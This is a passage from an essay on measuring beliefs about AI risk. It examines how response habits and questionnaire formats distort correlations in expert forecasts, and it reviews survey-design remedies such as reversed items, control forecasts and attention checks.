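| AI surpasses humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The thousand-year question included outcomes less extreme than existential catastrophe, such as AI halving the human population or reducing average well-being below 4 out of 10. The sceptics gave it 30%, so they are willing to give bad outcomes high numbers. The concerned participants did not give higher numbers to everything, since their median for powerful AI was slightly below the sceptics'.

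A pull towards 50% also doesn't explain the main disagreement. Turning 0.12% into 20% would require a shift of about 40% of the way to 50%. The same pull would turn the sceptics' 30% into 38%, close to the concerned group's answer, but it would turn the sceptics' 90% into 74%, far below the concerned group's 88%.

The question about the year AI displaces humans is better evidence of real disagreement, because how a forecaster tends to use percentages should have little effect on a date. The two groups' medians were 405 years apart. The sceptics also gave reasons for their numbers, starting from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from cases in which a more intelligent species had driven others to extinction.

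Some of the sceptics' comments seem to reflect a real disagreement about probability rather than a different use of the scale. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another, who identified as "risk concerned" despite belonging to the sceptical group, said they thought extinction by 2100 much less likely than some others did. Both seem to have shared the view that even a small risk of losing everything deserves a serious response.

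Scale use could still contribute to the gap. If the concerned participants agreed with the sceptics but never wrote less than 5% for a serious danger, this habit would account for only about 5 of the 20 percentage points between the medians. On a logarithmic scale, however, it would account for almost three quarters of the gap, because 5% is about 40 times the sceptics' median of 0.12%.

The collaboration is also a limited test of the correlation across topics. The organisers chose people because they disagreed about AI, and the central question was only about AI. The 1% pull that would explain the groups' gap on nuclear extinction in the XPT would turn an answer of 30% into 30.2%. A habit that weak could make forecasts of very unlikely disasters correlate but go unnoticed in the 22 participants' other forecasts.

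The correlation may also come from differences in how the two groups reason, rather than from pessimism or scale use. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that concerned participants gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, while sceptics doubted that such arguments help to predict the future. A person who distrusts these arguments will probably give low estimates for any unprecedented disaster, whether it involves AI or an engineered virus. This distrust should affect forecasts of unprecedented events more than forecasts of common ones, which fits the groups' agreement on short-run indicators.

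One reader of the institute's summary objected that this difference can't count as a general worldview until someone shows that the concerned group reasons the same way on other subjects. The group might trust long arguments only when the conclusion is that AI is dangerous. In that case, the difference could explain high AI estimates but not high estimates for nuclear war.

There is even less evidence about temperament. A commenter on the XPT proposed giving the participants personality tests, suspecting that people who worry about AI are more open to unusual ideas and more inclined to see the world as dangerous. Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that the sceptics spent longer on each question and met deadlines more often, which may indicate conscientiousness. They name personality as a subject for future research. General pessimism could plausibly explain the XPT's correlation, but nobody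 has properly examined whether it does.

### Twenty-four risks on one scale

In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to judge 24 AI risks in the same format. They used a three-round Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. For each risk, the experts divided their probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. The average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks if organisations and governments took no new measures against AI risks.

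The results section reports no correlations between an expert's ratings of different risks. The study says that catastrophic outcomes are likely to be correlated, but this refers to the events, not the ratings. The data are public, so other researchers could calculate how the answers correlate. Their sets of answers would be incomplete, because experts rated severity only for risks within their own expertise.

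They would also have to allow for how experts interpreted the scale. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's public summary, lists ten areas of harm, from physical injury to privacy. Harm counted as catastrophic if it involved, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. A loss of $100 billion is surely easier to imagine within five years than a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts may have focused on one area of harm and given less attention to others.

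If each expert thought of the same kind of harm for every risk, the ratings would correlate even if the experts did not differ in their beliefs. Suppose half of them think mainly of money and put the chance of catastrophe at 20% on average for each risk, while the other half think mainly of deaths and put it at 5%. If answers within each half are otherwise unrelated and have a standard deviation of 10 points, any two risks correlate at 0.36. An expert who habitually gives high numbers would be hard to distinguish from one who had the financial threshold in mind.

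The five severity levels could also affect the answers of unsure experts. An expert with no idea might spread the probability evenly across the levels and so give catastrophe 20%. If a quarter of the experts did this, they would add 5 percentage points to the average probability of catastrophe for every risk, even if everyone else thought the risk was harmless. All 24 risks had an average of at least 5%, even when experts were asked to assume practical efforts to reduce the dangers. Spreading the probability evenly can't explain the results as a whole, because the five worst risks had average severity ratings above the midpoint, but it could raise the lowest probabilities considerably.

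Another question in the study avoids these problems because all the experts saw the full list and chose the three risks that concerned them most. Someone who thinks everything is dangerous still gets only three choices, so a habit of giving high ratings has no effect. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), followed by the concentration of power (23.5%). Overreliance on AI came eighth, although it was only twentieth by severity. Correlations between these choices could show which concerns go together, but they would average about −0.04 because choosing one risk leaves fewer choices for the others.

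The institute's newer project could help separate a temporary reaction to a questionnaire from a lasting tendency. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, describes monthly surveys that track the beliefs of experts, superforecasters and the public about AI's capabilities, adoption and effects. Nobody seems to have published correlations between panellists' answers to different questions. Because the same people answer repeatedly, researchers could test whether those who give high numbers one month also do so months later on an unrelated question about AI. To distinguish pessimism from a habit of giving high numbers, they would need to include questions about good outcomes that most panellists consider unlikely.

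## How large is the inflation in fields that have measured it?

Surveys about AI rarely ask the same people about the same beliefs in several formats, so it is hard to tell how much the format affects the answers. Researchers who study workplaces and consumers have far more data of this kind. They disagree about whether the problem is serious, but their estimates give a rough idea of how large the effect might be in AI surveys.

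### Seven estimates of the method share

The trait and method shares in the earlier arithmetic, 41% and 24%, are Podsakoff and colleagues' averages across seven analyses. Most of these analyses pooled multitrait-multimethod matrices, the tables of correlations that Campbell and Fiske introduced.

The analysts fitted a model in which, as in the earlier formula, every measure depends on a trait factor, a method factor and random error. Software searches for the loadings (how strongly each measure is linked to each factor) that best reproduce all the correlations in the table. On a standard scale, the square of a loading is the share of a measure's variance that comes from that factor, so a loading of 0.49 on the method factor means a method share of 24%.

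| Subject and year of the analysis | Trait | Method | Random error | True correlation at which the distortions cancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing, psychology, education and business, 1987 | 42% | 26% | 32% | 0.45 |
| Jobs and workplaces, 1989 | 48% | 25% | 21% | 0.48 |
| Various subjects, 1990 | 42% | 22% | 36% | 0.38 |
| Social sciences, 1998 | 46% | 32% | 22% | 0.59 |
| Health care, 2000 | 36% | 30% | 34% | 0.47 |
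| Factories, 2004 | 36% | 18% | 46% | 0.28 |
| Organisational research, 2010 | 40% | 18% | 42% | 0.30 |
| Average | 41% | 24% | 33% | 0.41 |

The 1989 figures are medians, so they need not add up to 100%. The last column applies the earlier correlation formula to two questions that share a method completely. The observed correlation is then t × r + m, where r is the true correlation. The observed and true correlations are equal when r = m ÷ (1 − t).

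The choice of analysis can change whether the observed correlation comes out too high or too low. If the true correlation between two beliefs is 0.50, the 1998 shares give an observed correlation of 0.55, and the 2010 shares give 0.38.

The method share also depends on the question. In the factory study, a manager, a superintendent and a research coordinator at each of 164 plants rated the plant's performance in the market. The "method", meaning which of the three answered, accounted for 4% of the variance in ratings of price but 25% in ratings of product quality. Prices are easier to check than quality, which may explain the difference. If so, the method share could also be high for questions about human extinction, where nobody can check the answer.

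### One person or two, one occasion or two

Podsakoff and colleagues also compared correlations between two measures from the same person with correlations between measures from two different people, using 233 correlations from 59 meta-analyses. To estimate the effect of timing, they used 236 correlations from 33 meta-analyses.

They call the result a "percentage of inflation", but it is a ratio. A figure of 165% means the same-source correlation was 1.65 times the other, or 65% higher, and 100% means no difference. The table gives the average ratios, with the 20th and 80th percentiles in brackets.

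| Predictor and outcome | Same source ÷ different sources | Same time ÷ different times |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 1.65 (1.09–2.18) | 1.21 (1.08–1.65) |
| Positive predictor, negative outcome | 1.98 (0.78–2.81) | 0.94 (0.84–1.09) |
| Both negative | 1.61 (1.43–1.81) | 1.44 (0.79–1.47) |
| Negative predictor, positive outcome | 2.51 (1.01–3.48) | 1.22 (0.88–1.46) |

Job satisfaction is an example of a positive measure and burnout of a negative one. Forecasts of two AI dangers would presumably count as a negative pair. The average timing ratio for negative pairs is 1.44, just below their 80th percentile, so most of them had a lower ratio. The averages give more weight to pairs that more studies had examined, and a few heavily studied pairs probably raised this one.

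Inflation can be large in percentage terms but small in absolute terms. In an experiment by Bert Weijters and co-authors, questionnaire items on unrelated subjects correlated at 0.04 when they were six places apart and at 0.09 when they were next to each other. The review reports this as an increase of 225%, but the correlation rose by only 0.05.

Measures in mixed pairs, such as abusive supervision and job satisfaction, normally correlate negatively, so a ratio above 1 means that using one source made the correlation more negative. Acquiescence would make it less negative, because someone who agrees with everything reports both an abusive boss and a satisfying job. The high ratios therefore need another explanation, such as a bad mood that makes both the boss and the job seem worse.

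### What a second rater doesn't know

Some of the gap between sources arises because the second person usually knows less, not because of bias. In *What is Method Variance and How Can We Cope With It?* (Brannick, Chan and colleagues, 2010), a panel discussion among specialists, Charles Lance recalled reviewing a paper in which employees and a coworker each reported on the same feature of the work environment. Employees' other answers had an average correlation of 0.33 with their own reports and 0.16 with the coworker's. Lance seriously questioned whether bias explained some of the paper's findings.

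A coworker's ignorance could produce the same gap. Without any shared method, an observed correlation is proportional to the square root of each measure's trait share. If the employee's experience accounted for 40% of the variance in the employee's own report but only 10% in the coworker's, the correlation would halve. The trait share would have to fall from 41% to about 16% to produce the average ratio of 1.61 for negative pairs this way. A ratio of 2.51 would require a fall to about 7%, which seems too low for ignorance to be the whole explanation.

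Sometimes the second person describes something different from the first. *Methodological Threat or Myth?* (Bozionelos and Simmering, 2022) gives the example of a study that asks managers about a company's personnel practices and employees about their job satisfaction. The managers can describe the official policy, but satisfaction may depend on how employees experience it.

The comparison can also understate the influence of method. Lance pointed out that two related sources, such as a child's two parents, can share a bias, which would inflate the correlation between their reports too.

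Measuring at two times avoids relying on a second rater who may know too little, but people's moods and opinions can change in between. Podsakoff and colleagues say it is unclear whether a delay counters response styles, and suggest this as a possible reason why separating measurements by time had less effect than separating them by source. The timing ratios are probably better evidence about temporary influences, such as mood or the memory of an earlier answer, than about lasting habits.

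### How much response styles contribute

All these ratios mix response styles with everything else that differs between two people or two occasions. Baumgartner and Steenkamp's *Response Styles in Marketing Research* examined the styles separately. According to Podsakoff and colleagues, five styles accounted for 27% of the variance in the size of the correlations between 14 consumer attitudes and traits measured by questionnaire.

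Fourteen constructs form 91 pairs, and response styles accounted for 27% of the variance in the correlations across those pairs. This does not mean that 27% of each correlation was false. If response styles had added exactly 0.10 to every correlation, they would have explained none of the variance, even though every correlation would have been too high. As an invented example, if the correlations had a standard deviation of 0.15, the part related to response styles would have a standard deviation of 0.15 × √0.27, or about 0.08.

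The study also found that the effect of response styles on a person's total score depended on the proportion of reverse-scored items and on how far the average score was from the midpoint of the scale. This fits the earlier formulas for agree–disagree statements.

Podsakoff and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Weijters and co-authors, which found that two response styles, acquiescence and extreme responding, were largely consistent throughout a survey. This seems to conflict with Krosnick's report of a correlation of only 0.34 between people's tendencies to agree with statements on two different subjects. But a score based on a few statements contains a lot of random error, so the underlying tendency may be more consistent than that figure suggests. Moving two AI questions to opposite ends of a survey would therefore probably not remove a correlation caused by response styles.

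### Is the problem exaggerated?

The charge that it is an urban legend that a shared method automatically inflates correlations comes from Spector (2006), in *Method Variance in Organizational Research Truth or Urban Legend?*. In the panel discussion, Spector suggested answering reviewers who complain of method variance by pointing to measures in the same survey that barely correlate. If the method itself raised every correlation, there should be few such measures.

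Bozionelos and Simmering cite a review in which the median correlation in personnel research and related fields was 0.16. If a shared method added 0.24 to every correlation, correlations that small would be common only if many true correlations were negative. But the median probably includes correlations between measures from different sources, so it is only weak evidence against inflation within one questionnaire.

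Spector had reached a similar conclusion in 1987. *Method Variance as an Artifact in Self-Reported Affect and Perceptions at Work* examined multitrait-multimethod data, studies of acquiescence and of the wish to look good, and comparisons of employees' reports of their absences with official records, and found little evidence that method variance was distorting the results. But the conclusion covers only "properly developed instruments" of the kind studied, and many AI surveys measure a belief with a single question that nobody has tested in this way.

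Lance and co-authors base their argument that random error offsets the inflation on the 2010 analysis in the table, where the method share was 18%. In the panel discussion, Lance cited life satisfaction research in which the average observed correlation was 0.30 and the estimated true correlation was 0.29. Lance added that the match was perhaps a coincidence and that nobody knew how common such offsetting was.

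Bozionelos and Simmering distinguish method variance from method bias, which occurs only when the variance is large enough to cause a wrong conclusion. They rely on a 2016 simulation by Fuller, Simmering and others. For questionnaires with typical reliability, inflation led to wrong conclusions only when method variance exceeded 60% of the total variance, and the threshold was higher for less reliable questionnaires. The largest of the seven estimates above is 32%.

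In *The biasing effect of common method variance*, Baumgartner, Weijters and Pieters (2021) used algebra instead of simulation and disagreed that the problem is mainly theoretical. They showed that random error does not always cancel the inflation, and that the inflation is larger when the true correlation is low. This makes 60% hard to accept as a general threshold. With 70 respondents, the false correlation of 0.24 in the earlier example of two unrelated beliefs would be statistically significant by the usual test.

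Bozionelos and Simmering reviewed 1,710 studies and concluded that the statistical tests in them seldom found meaningful distortion from method variance. Podsakoff and colleagues reply that most of these tests are too limited to justify that conclusion, because a test that often misses method variance cannot show that it is rare.

Some of the dispute comes from applying different tests to the same data. Bozionelos and Simmering describe three groups that analysed the same datasets between 1987 and 1990. Williams and co-authors tested whether adding a method factor improved the model, found that it did, and concluded that the problem was serious. Spector checked whether correlations within one method differed much from correlations across methods, and concluded that the problem might be mythical. Bagozzi and Yi tested whether the links between the method factor and the individual measures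 were significant, and reached a conclusion between the other two.

The positions have moved closer together more recently. Spector, Rosen and colleagues (2019) argue in *A New Perspective on Method Variance* that several sources of method variance affect each measure. Larry Williams, a co-author of that paper, also co-wrote the 2024 review, which likewise reports that method effects differ from item to item.

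AI surveys are more likely to overstate than understate the correlation between beliefs that have little to do with each other, such as beliefs about AI and about asteroids. Beliefs about closely related outcomes, such as extinction and permanent disempowerment by AI, probably have a high true correlation, which a survey is more likely to understate.

### From job satisfaction to AI forecasts

The source ratios are the hardest figures to apply to AI, because nobody else can report a person's forecast. Podsakoff and colleagues note that observers have to infer attitudes and beliefs from behaviour. A coworker may notice that somebody dislikes their job, but can't tell from behaviour whether that person puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 3% or 10%. A colleague who knows the number has probably heard it from the forecaster, in which case it already includes any habit the forecaster has of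 giving high or low numbers.

Those ratios are also too high for this purpose, because they treat the effects of a person's outlook and inferences as method effects, when in a survey about AI these are part of what the person believes. If forecasts of two AI dangers correlated at 0.50, dividing by 1.61 would reduce the correlation to 0.31, but some of the 0.19 removed could be real opinion.

Experts may be less prone to method effects than employees or consumers. Podsakoff and colleagues expect the greatest problems when respondents have little experience of thinking about the topic, when they don't care about it, or when the questions are abstract or ambiguous. The first two conditions should be less of a problem among AI researchers. But a question about the permanent disempowerment of humanity is abstract for anybody, and expertise can encourage some response styles. *What if fully agree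 doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (2017), an article about international surveys, reports that people who had learned more about national differences gave more extreme answers to questions about behaviour, probably because they felt more confident, but not to questions about performance.

Workplace questionnaires typically use scales with only a few options, which limits how far one person's answer can be from everyone else's. On a percentage scale, the same response habit can have a tiny or a huge effect, depending on how close most answers are to zero. A method share of 24% may therefore be too high for a question about whether AGI will exist by 2050 and much too low for one about extinction.

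A direct estimate would require the same forecasters to report several beliefs in several formats. The Forecasting Research Institute's public survey comes close, because the same people estimated both the total risk of extinction and the risk from AI, first in percentages and then in odds. However, the published medians do not show how those answers correlated. If people's two percentage answers correlated more strongly with each other than their AI answers did across the two formats, that would suggest a large method effect, as a similar pattern did in schoolchildren's ratings of courtesy and honesty. It would not prove one, because the total risk includes the risk from AI, and the examples shown with the odds may have changed some people's minds.

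## Which questionnaire designs keep method apart from belief?

Only forecasters can report their own beliefs, but researchers can vary almost everything else about a survey, including the wording of statements, the answer format and the day on which people answer. Each change counters some response habits but not others, and most make the survey longer or harder to answer.

### Statements and their opposites

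Reverse-keyed items, in which agreement signals the opposite view, are the standard remedy for acquiescence. Suppose people rate "Advanced AI is dangerous" and "Advanced AI is harmless" from 1 to 5. A moderately worried person would answer 4 and 2. If a habit of agreeing adds one point to each, the answers become 5 and 3. The researcher subtracts the second answer from 6, so that a high number means worry on both statements, and averages the two:

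score = (first answer + 6 − second answer) ÷ 2

The score is 4 with or without the habit, because a shift that raises both answers equally drops out.

The shift drops out of the score for the pair, but it still weakens the correlation between the two statements. A researcher who wants to know whether people who expect AGI soon also think AI is dangerous therefore needs a balanced pair on each subject and should correlate the two scores. Balanced pairs don't remove extreme responding, since someone who stretches answers of 4 and 2 into 5 and 1 gets a score of 5 rather than 4. The shift also doesn't fully cancel if people agree more readily with one of the statements, as Hill and Roberts' respondents did when a claim suited their side.

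Item wording can change correlations substantially. Podsakoff and colleagues cite a 1994 study of job stress and job satisfaction in which the average correlation was 0.50 before the researchers controlled for item wording and 0.21 afterwards. But reverse-keyed items can also make a questionnaire less reliable and produce spurious factors, partly because people who have settled into a pattern of answering may overlook the reversal.

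An invented example shows how misreading creates a factor. Most respondents agree with a set of statements expressing worry, averaging 4, and disagree with the reversed versions, averaging 2. One in ten overlooks the reversals and averages 4 on both sets, which is 2 points higher than everyone else on each reversed statement. By the earlier formula for a small group, this difference adds 0.1 × 0.9 × 2², or 0.36, to the covariance between any two reversed statements. If answers otherwise have a standard deviation of 1.2, the added correlation is 0.36 ÷ (1.44 + 0.36), or 0.20. Only the reversed statements share this added correlation, so software will represent it as a separate factor even though it has nothing to do with opinion.

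Scattering reversed statements through a questionnaire and warning people about them seems safer than putting each statement next to its reversal. In one study that Podsakoff and colleagues describe, warning people that some statements were reversed reduced careless answers but did not eliminate them. Adjacent placement is meant to help people notice the difference, but in an experiment by Weijters and co-authors, people contradicted themselves more when the opposites were side by side. Reversed pairs correlated at −0.26 when they were at least six places apart and at only −0.06 when they were adjacent.

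### Do people have two attitudes to AI?

On general attitude scales, it can be hard to tell a wording effect from an opinion. The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS) has 12 favourable statements and 8 unfavourable ones, rated from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, which used the scale, gives as examples "Artificially intelligent systems can help people feel happier" and "I find Artificial Intelligence sinister". The scale's developers advise against combining the two sets into one total because the answers form two factors.

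Arees, Guntín and colleagues (2025), in *Spanish Adaptation and Validation of the General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*, found the same division among 644 people in Spain. A single-factor model fitted the answers badly, but a two-factor model fitted acceptably after they dropped four weak items and let the errors of three pairs of items correlate. With the unfavourable statements reverse-scored, the two factors correlated at 0.48, whereas a single attitude should have produced a correlation close to 1. Arees and colleagues think this reflects ambivalence.

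Acquiescence could explain much of it. In their final model, the factors account for about 44% of the variance in a typical item. Suppose that 33% comes from one attitude that all the statements share and the other 11% from a habit of agreeing, the share in the earlier invented example. Within each set of statements the two add up. Between the sets, reverse scoring turns the habit into a negative contribution, so the factors would correlate at

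(0.33 − 0.11) ÷ 0.44 = 0.50

That is almost exactly what Arees and colleagues found, even though everyone in the example has a single attitude. If the habit of agreeing accounted for only 5% of the variance, favourable and unfavourable views would have to correlate at about 0.67 to produce the observed figure. The one-factor model's poor fit doesn't settle the question, because the model doesn't include a habit of agreeing and would fit badly in either case.

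Comparison with a second scale doesn't separate method from belief either. Arees and colleagues also used the Attitude towards Artificial Intelligence scale, which measures acceptance and fear with the same five answer options. The GAAIS's unfavourable statements correlated at 0.80 with fear and 0.46 with acceptance. Real ambivalence would produce this pattern, but so would acquiescence, which strengthens correlations between statements that point the same way and weakens the others.

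Still, some of the ambivalence must be real. "Artificial intelligence can provide new economic opportunities for this country" and "Artificial intelligence is used to spy on people" are not opposites, and many sensible people would accept both. In a 2024 Spanish national survey that Arees and colleagues cite, about half of respondents named more efficient processes as a benefit of AI, and 42% were concerned about the security of personal data.

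Results from the ATTARI-12, a shorter scale, make a wording effect look more likely. *Attitudes towards AI* treats the scale's items as measures of one attitude, while allowing for small differences between statements about thoughts, feelings and behaviour. *Measuring attitudes toward artificial intelligence* reports that the items in a Chinese version split into positive and negative statements rather than by content, and that the three intended components correlated with one another at more than 0.98. It attributes the split to people organising their attitudes by emotional tone. But people who agree too readily, or who don't notice that some items are reverse-worded, would produce the same split.

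Some scales have only one factor. The review *Contemporary AI attitude scale research* reports that one of them, the AIAS-4, kept a single factor when adapted into several languages. This would be weak evidence against ambivalence if all the items favoured AI, because a scale without negative statements can't split into separate factors for positive and negative wording.

A better test would state each claim both ways, for example that AI will create jobs and that it won't, and that governments use AI to spy on people and that they don't. If people hold separate views of benefits and harms, the two statements about jobs should form one group and the two about spying another. If the factors come from wording, "AI will create jobs" should group with "governments do not use AI to spy on people", because both favour AI.

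### Asking people to choose

A survey can also ask people to choose between opposing views instead of agreeing or disagreeing with a statement. For example, it can ask whether future AIs are more likely to remain tools or to develop their own goals, with a few steps in between, rather than whether people agree that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own. People who tend to agree with any statement then have no statement to agree with. Field's question about when to build AGI had this form.

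Psychologists have replaced the agreement scale with full-sentence options in well-known questionnaires on self-esteem, conscientiousness and depression. The answers were about as reliable as before, and the items formed fewer factors, which made more theoretical sense. This is encouraging for AI surveys, where a single disagreement could easily be mistaken for two separate ones.

The main difficulty is writing two options that cover the serious positions without caricaturing either, which is hard when experts disagree about what the positions are. A lazy respondent can still pick the first option every time, so the order should be randomized across respondents. People who habitually choose end points will also do so on any scale that has them.

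### Does it help to vary the answer scale?

Many guides advise using different answer scales for different subjects, on the theory that people who keep seeing the same scale stop thinking and repeat their earlier answers. The evidence is mixed.

Spector and Nixon (2019), in *How Often Do I Agree*, tested whether a shared response format inflates correlations between common measures of work stressors and strain. Some questions asked whether people agreed with a statement, and others asked how often something happened. Spector describes the three experiments in *Item Format Method Variance*. In the first, everybody rated the stressors in both formats, and in the second, each person was randomly given one format. Neither experiment gave much evidence that the format affected correlations with strain. The third varied the format of both the stressor and strain questions, so that the formats matched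 for some people and differed for others. Correlations were more often lower than higher in the matched groups, contrary to the idea that a shared format inflates them.

By contrast, Podsakoff and colleagues report an analysis of research on helpful behaviour at work and performance ratings, in which the relationship between the two was 39% stronger in studies that measured both on scales with the same number of points. Those studies may also have differed from the others in other ways, whereas Spector and Nixon assigned formats at random. Two other papers found that helpful and harmful behaviour at work were more strongly related when people rated agreement than when they rated frequency.

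The experiments are the stronger evidence, but they tested a small change. Agreement and frequency scales both offer a short row of options, and a person who favours the end of one will probably favour the end of the other. The results therefore suggest that relabelling a scale does little, not that response styles have no effect. They are also weak evidence about AI forecasts, where switching from percentages to odds (with examples) changed a median by a factor of 750,000. Varying the number of scale points takes almost no effort, but it is not a reliable way to remove a response style.

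### Percentages, odds, years, quantiles and rankings

A forecast can take several forms that differ far more than two rating scales do.

| Format | What it helps with | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | Easy comparison with earlier surveys | Rounding, and 50 as "no idea" |
| Odds of 1 in N | Separating very small probabilities | Examples shown with it can act as anchors |
| Year | Habits in using percentages | Needs a separate answer for "never" |
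| Quantiles | Uncertainty about dates and quantities | Confuses some people, and doesn't suit yes-or-no events |
| Ranking | Any habit of giving high or low numbers | Also removes general worry |

The last row matters most for correlations. In a ranking of five dangers, a person who would write 1% for everything and a person who would write 20% give the same answer if they put the dangers in the same order. The same is true of a person who really thinks all five are negligible and a person who is afraid of all of them. Moving one danger up also moves others down, so if all the ranks vary equally, their average correlation is −1 ÷ (5 − 1), or −0.25. A ranking can show which fears go together relative to the rest, but not whether people who fear one danger tend to fear them all.

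A quantile question, such as AI Impacts' fixed-probabilities version, fixes a probability and asks for the corresponding quantity. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) notes that this version and the fixed-years version are logically equivalent, but that AI experts didn't treat them as equivalent. It found no clear guidance in earlier research on which is more accurate.

Zhu and colleagues have since compared the two formats on questions such as the future exchange rate of the dollar against the rouble. Accuracy in the first survey correlated with accuracy in the fifth at 0.58 when people gave quantiles, but at only 0.26 when they divided 100% among ranges of values. Quantiles therefore seem better for identifying good forecasters, although some respondents entered values that fell as the probabilities rose, or that rose and then fell, apparently because they had misunderstood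 the task. Consistent accuracy could also reflect a method effect, because someone who habitually gives sensibly wide ranges could score similarly from one survey to the next without any knowledge of the subject.

Asking for a whole distribution also seems to weaken anchors. In *Anchoring and Subjective Belief Distributions*, Holm, Samahita and colleagues (2024) asked 732 people about past hotel prices in Rome. Most first said whether the average price was above or below a given number, either $134 or $546. Some people then estimated the average, while others described how the prices were distributed. The gap between the low-anchor and high-anchor groups was 2.4 times as large among people who estimated the average as among those who described the distribution. If differences between people's reactions to anchors also shrank by a factor of 2.4 on each of two questions, the covariance they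 create would fall by a factor of 2.4², or nearly 6.

The anchors still made people's distributions narrower than those of a group that saw no anchor, and the distributions leaned towards the anchor. Participants also needed explanations of terms such as "histogram" and had to answer control questions correctly before going on. An AI survey that already loses half its experts might lose too many more if it added these steps.

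Other formats have failed with busy specialists. Van der Gaag and colleagues asked their two cancer experts to imagine a hundred patients with given characteristics, but the disease was so rare in the Netherlands that the experts found this difficult or impossible. Choosing between lotteries took too long, and many of the lotteries described situations so rare or unethical that the experts could barely imagine them. AI forecasters would probably find it no easier to imagine a hundred worlds that have just built AGI.

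### An event and its complement

A questionnaire can ask for both the probability that an event will happen and the probability that it will not (its complement). This is the forecasting version of a reverse-keyed item. If someone thinks an event has a 20% chance but adds 5 points to every percentage, they will answer 25% and 85%. These total 110%, and half the excess over 100% is the person's shift. Averaging the first answer with 100 minus the second removes the shift and gives (25 + 15) ÷ 2, or 20%.

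This check cannot detect a pull towards 50%. Someone who believes the risk is 1% and moves every answer a tenth of the way to 50% will report 5.9% for the event and 94.1% for its complement, which add up to 100%. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* cites research showing that this kind of error is common, so the gap is serious.

Dividing the future into three outcomes would help measure how far answers are pulled towards 50%. Suppose the same person is asked separately for the chance of human extinction caused by AI, extinction from another cause, and no extinction by 2100. They believe the chances are 1%, 1% and 98%, but report 5.9%, 5.9% and 93.2%, which add up to 105%. If each answer moves a fraction w of the way from the person's belief towards 50%, the three answers add up to (100 + 50w)%, so the excess of 5 points means that w is 0.1. Adding a fixed amount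 to each answer would also push the total above 100%, but the two-outcome check can detect that habit separately.

The method introduces its own error, because people tend to assign an event a higher total probability when a survey splits it into parts. It also depends on people answering each question independently. Anyone who sees the questions together will subtract from 100, so the questions should be far apart in the questionnaire, and the software must not force the answers to add up to 100.

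### Forecasts that should have nothing to do with AI

A control forecast concerns something unrelated to the belief under study, so it reveals how a person uses the scale. It is the most direct remedy for the response habits that make small percentages correlate. A control about good news, such as the cancer cure in the earlier example, can separate those habits from pessimism. Researchers can also use the correlation with a control forecast in later statistical corrections.

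The control question has to be about as unlikely as the AI event, because some response habits affect answers only when probabilities are near zero. It should also come after the AI questions or on another day, since a tiny probability shown first may anchor the AI forecasts.

Some control questions have known answers, like the one Karger proposed about lightning deaths. But a respondent may answer far too high because they know little about lightning, not because they have a habit of giving high answers. A question about dice avoids that problem, but the answer then depends on skill at arithmetic.

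In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the Forecasting Research Institute and Morris (2023) proposed a better control. The institute planned to give top forecasters good incentives and put them in simulated worlds where the researchers know the true probabilities. It also wanted to see whether forecasters contradict themselves about tiny probabilities, and to test comparisons such as whether a risk is higher or lower than that of being struck by lightning. According to the post, people tend to ignore very small probabilities until asked about them, and then to overestimate them.

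The institute does not seem to have published results from this work, so we don't yet know whether skilled forecasters can reliably tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, or which format helps them most.

Stan Pinsent, a reader of the post, suggested asking first for an order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then for a more exact figure. This would not require a list of comparison events, such as being struck by lightning or a newborn becoming president, although the ranges could influence people too. Pinsent also suggested showing forecasters what their answers imply, for instance that natural pandemics make up 80% of their total biological risk, and letting them revise. That should make forecasts more coherent, but it also encourages people to match one answer to another, which can itself create a correlation. A researcher would therefore want to keep the original answers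 too.

### Separating the answers

If people adjust an answer to fit one they have just given, putting time between the two questions should help. According to Podsakoff and colleagues, a delay of three weeks to a month can weaken correlations appreciably, while an hour does not. A delay also removes the effect of a passing mood, but it does much less to reduce the effect of lasting answering habits.

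A delay between questions causes problems in surveys about AI because some respondents drop out, and a new model released between sessions may change what the rest believe. A weaker correlation could then mean either that the researchers had removed a method effect or that people had changed their minds. Asking some people both questions in each session would help estimate how much opinions had changed.

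An unrelated task in the middle of a survey might also reduce common method variance. In an unpublished experiment that Podsakoff and colleagues describe, Rubenstein and co-workers tested whether such a task weakened 39 correlations as much as a two-week delay or a second rater did. A five-minute task did so for none of them, a 7.5-minute task for 20, and a ten-minute task for only 12. There is no obvious reason for the ten-minute task to work less well than the 7.5-minute one, so the result needs repeating. The 7.5-minute task did succeed for all four correlations between attitudes, which are the study's closest equivalent to opinions about AI.

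Moving questions apart takes less effort. In data from Weijters and co-authors, similar statements correlated at 0.62 when adjacent and at 0.35 when at least six places apart. Some of that drop may be a loss of real information, if people understand a statement better beside a related one.

The most complete way to separate method from belief is to ask different people for each answer. Researchers who study teams sometimes ask half of each team about one subject and the other half about another, and then correlate the team averages. An AI survey could do the same with laboratories, asking half the researchers in each for an AGI date and the other half for a risk estimate. No individual's response habits could then affect both answers. But the survey would need many laboratories, and it would show only whether those with earlier average AGI dates also have higher average risk estimates. Response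 habits that colleagues share would still affect both averages.

### Attention checks and anonymity

Attention checks are meant to catch careless responding. The GAAIS includes an item that only tests whether people have read the questions, so that researchers can exclude those who answered at random. Psychiatric research by Zorowitz and colleagues showed that excluding careless respondents can remove a false correlation.

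A single attention check catches only some of the people who answer at random. If one of five boxes is correct, a person ticking a box at random passes a fifth of the time, so if 10% of a sample answered this way, about 2% of the sample would answer at random and still pass. By the earlier arithmetic, that is enough to matter for rare events. If 98% of respondents average 1% on two unrelated questions with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the other 2% choose percentages at random, the answers to the two questions correlate at about 0.70. Attention checks also miss attentive people who write 50 because they have no idea, and probably miss language models, which are good at following instructions.

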